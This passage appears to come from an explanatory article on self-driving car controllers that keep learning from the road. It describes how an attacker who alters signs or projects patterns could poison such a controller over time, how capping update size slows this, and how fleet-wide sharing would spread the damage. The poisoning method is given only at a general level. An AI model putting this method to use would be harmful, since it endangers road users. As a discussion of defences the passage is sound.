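An attacker could exploit the updates. Someone who alters a sign or projects a pattern onto the road can normally mislead a controller only while it observes the change. Wulfmeier and colleagues warn that if the controller trains on what it observes, the attack could distort the model for much longer. Limiting the size of each update, as COLA does, slows this down, but an attacker with daily access to the same road could make many small changes. Sharing updates across a fleet would spread the damage to cars that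 had never driven on that road. A fixed controller with a warning system avoids this problem but is open to a simpler attack, in which a strange enough pattern makes every passing car stop.
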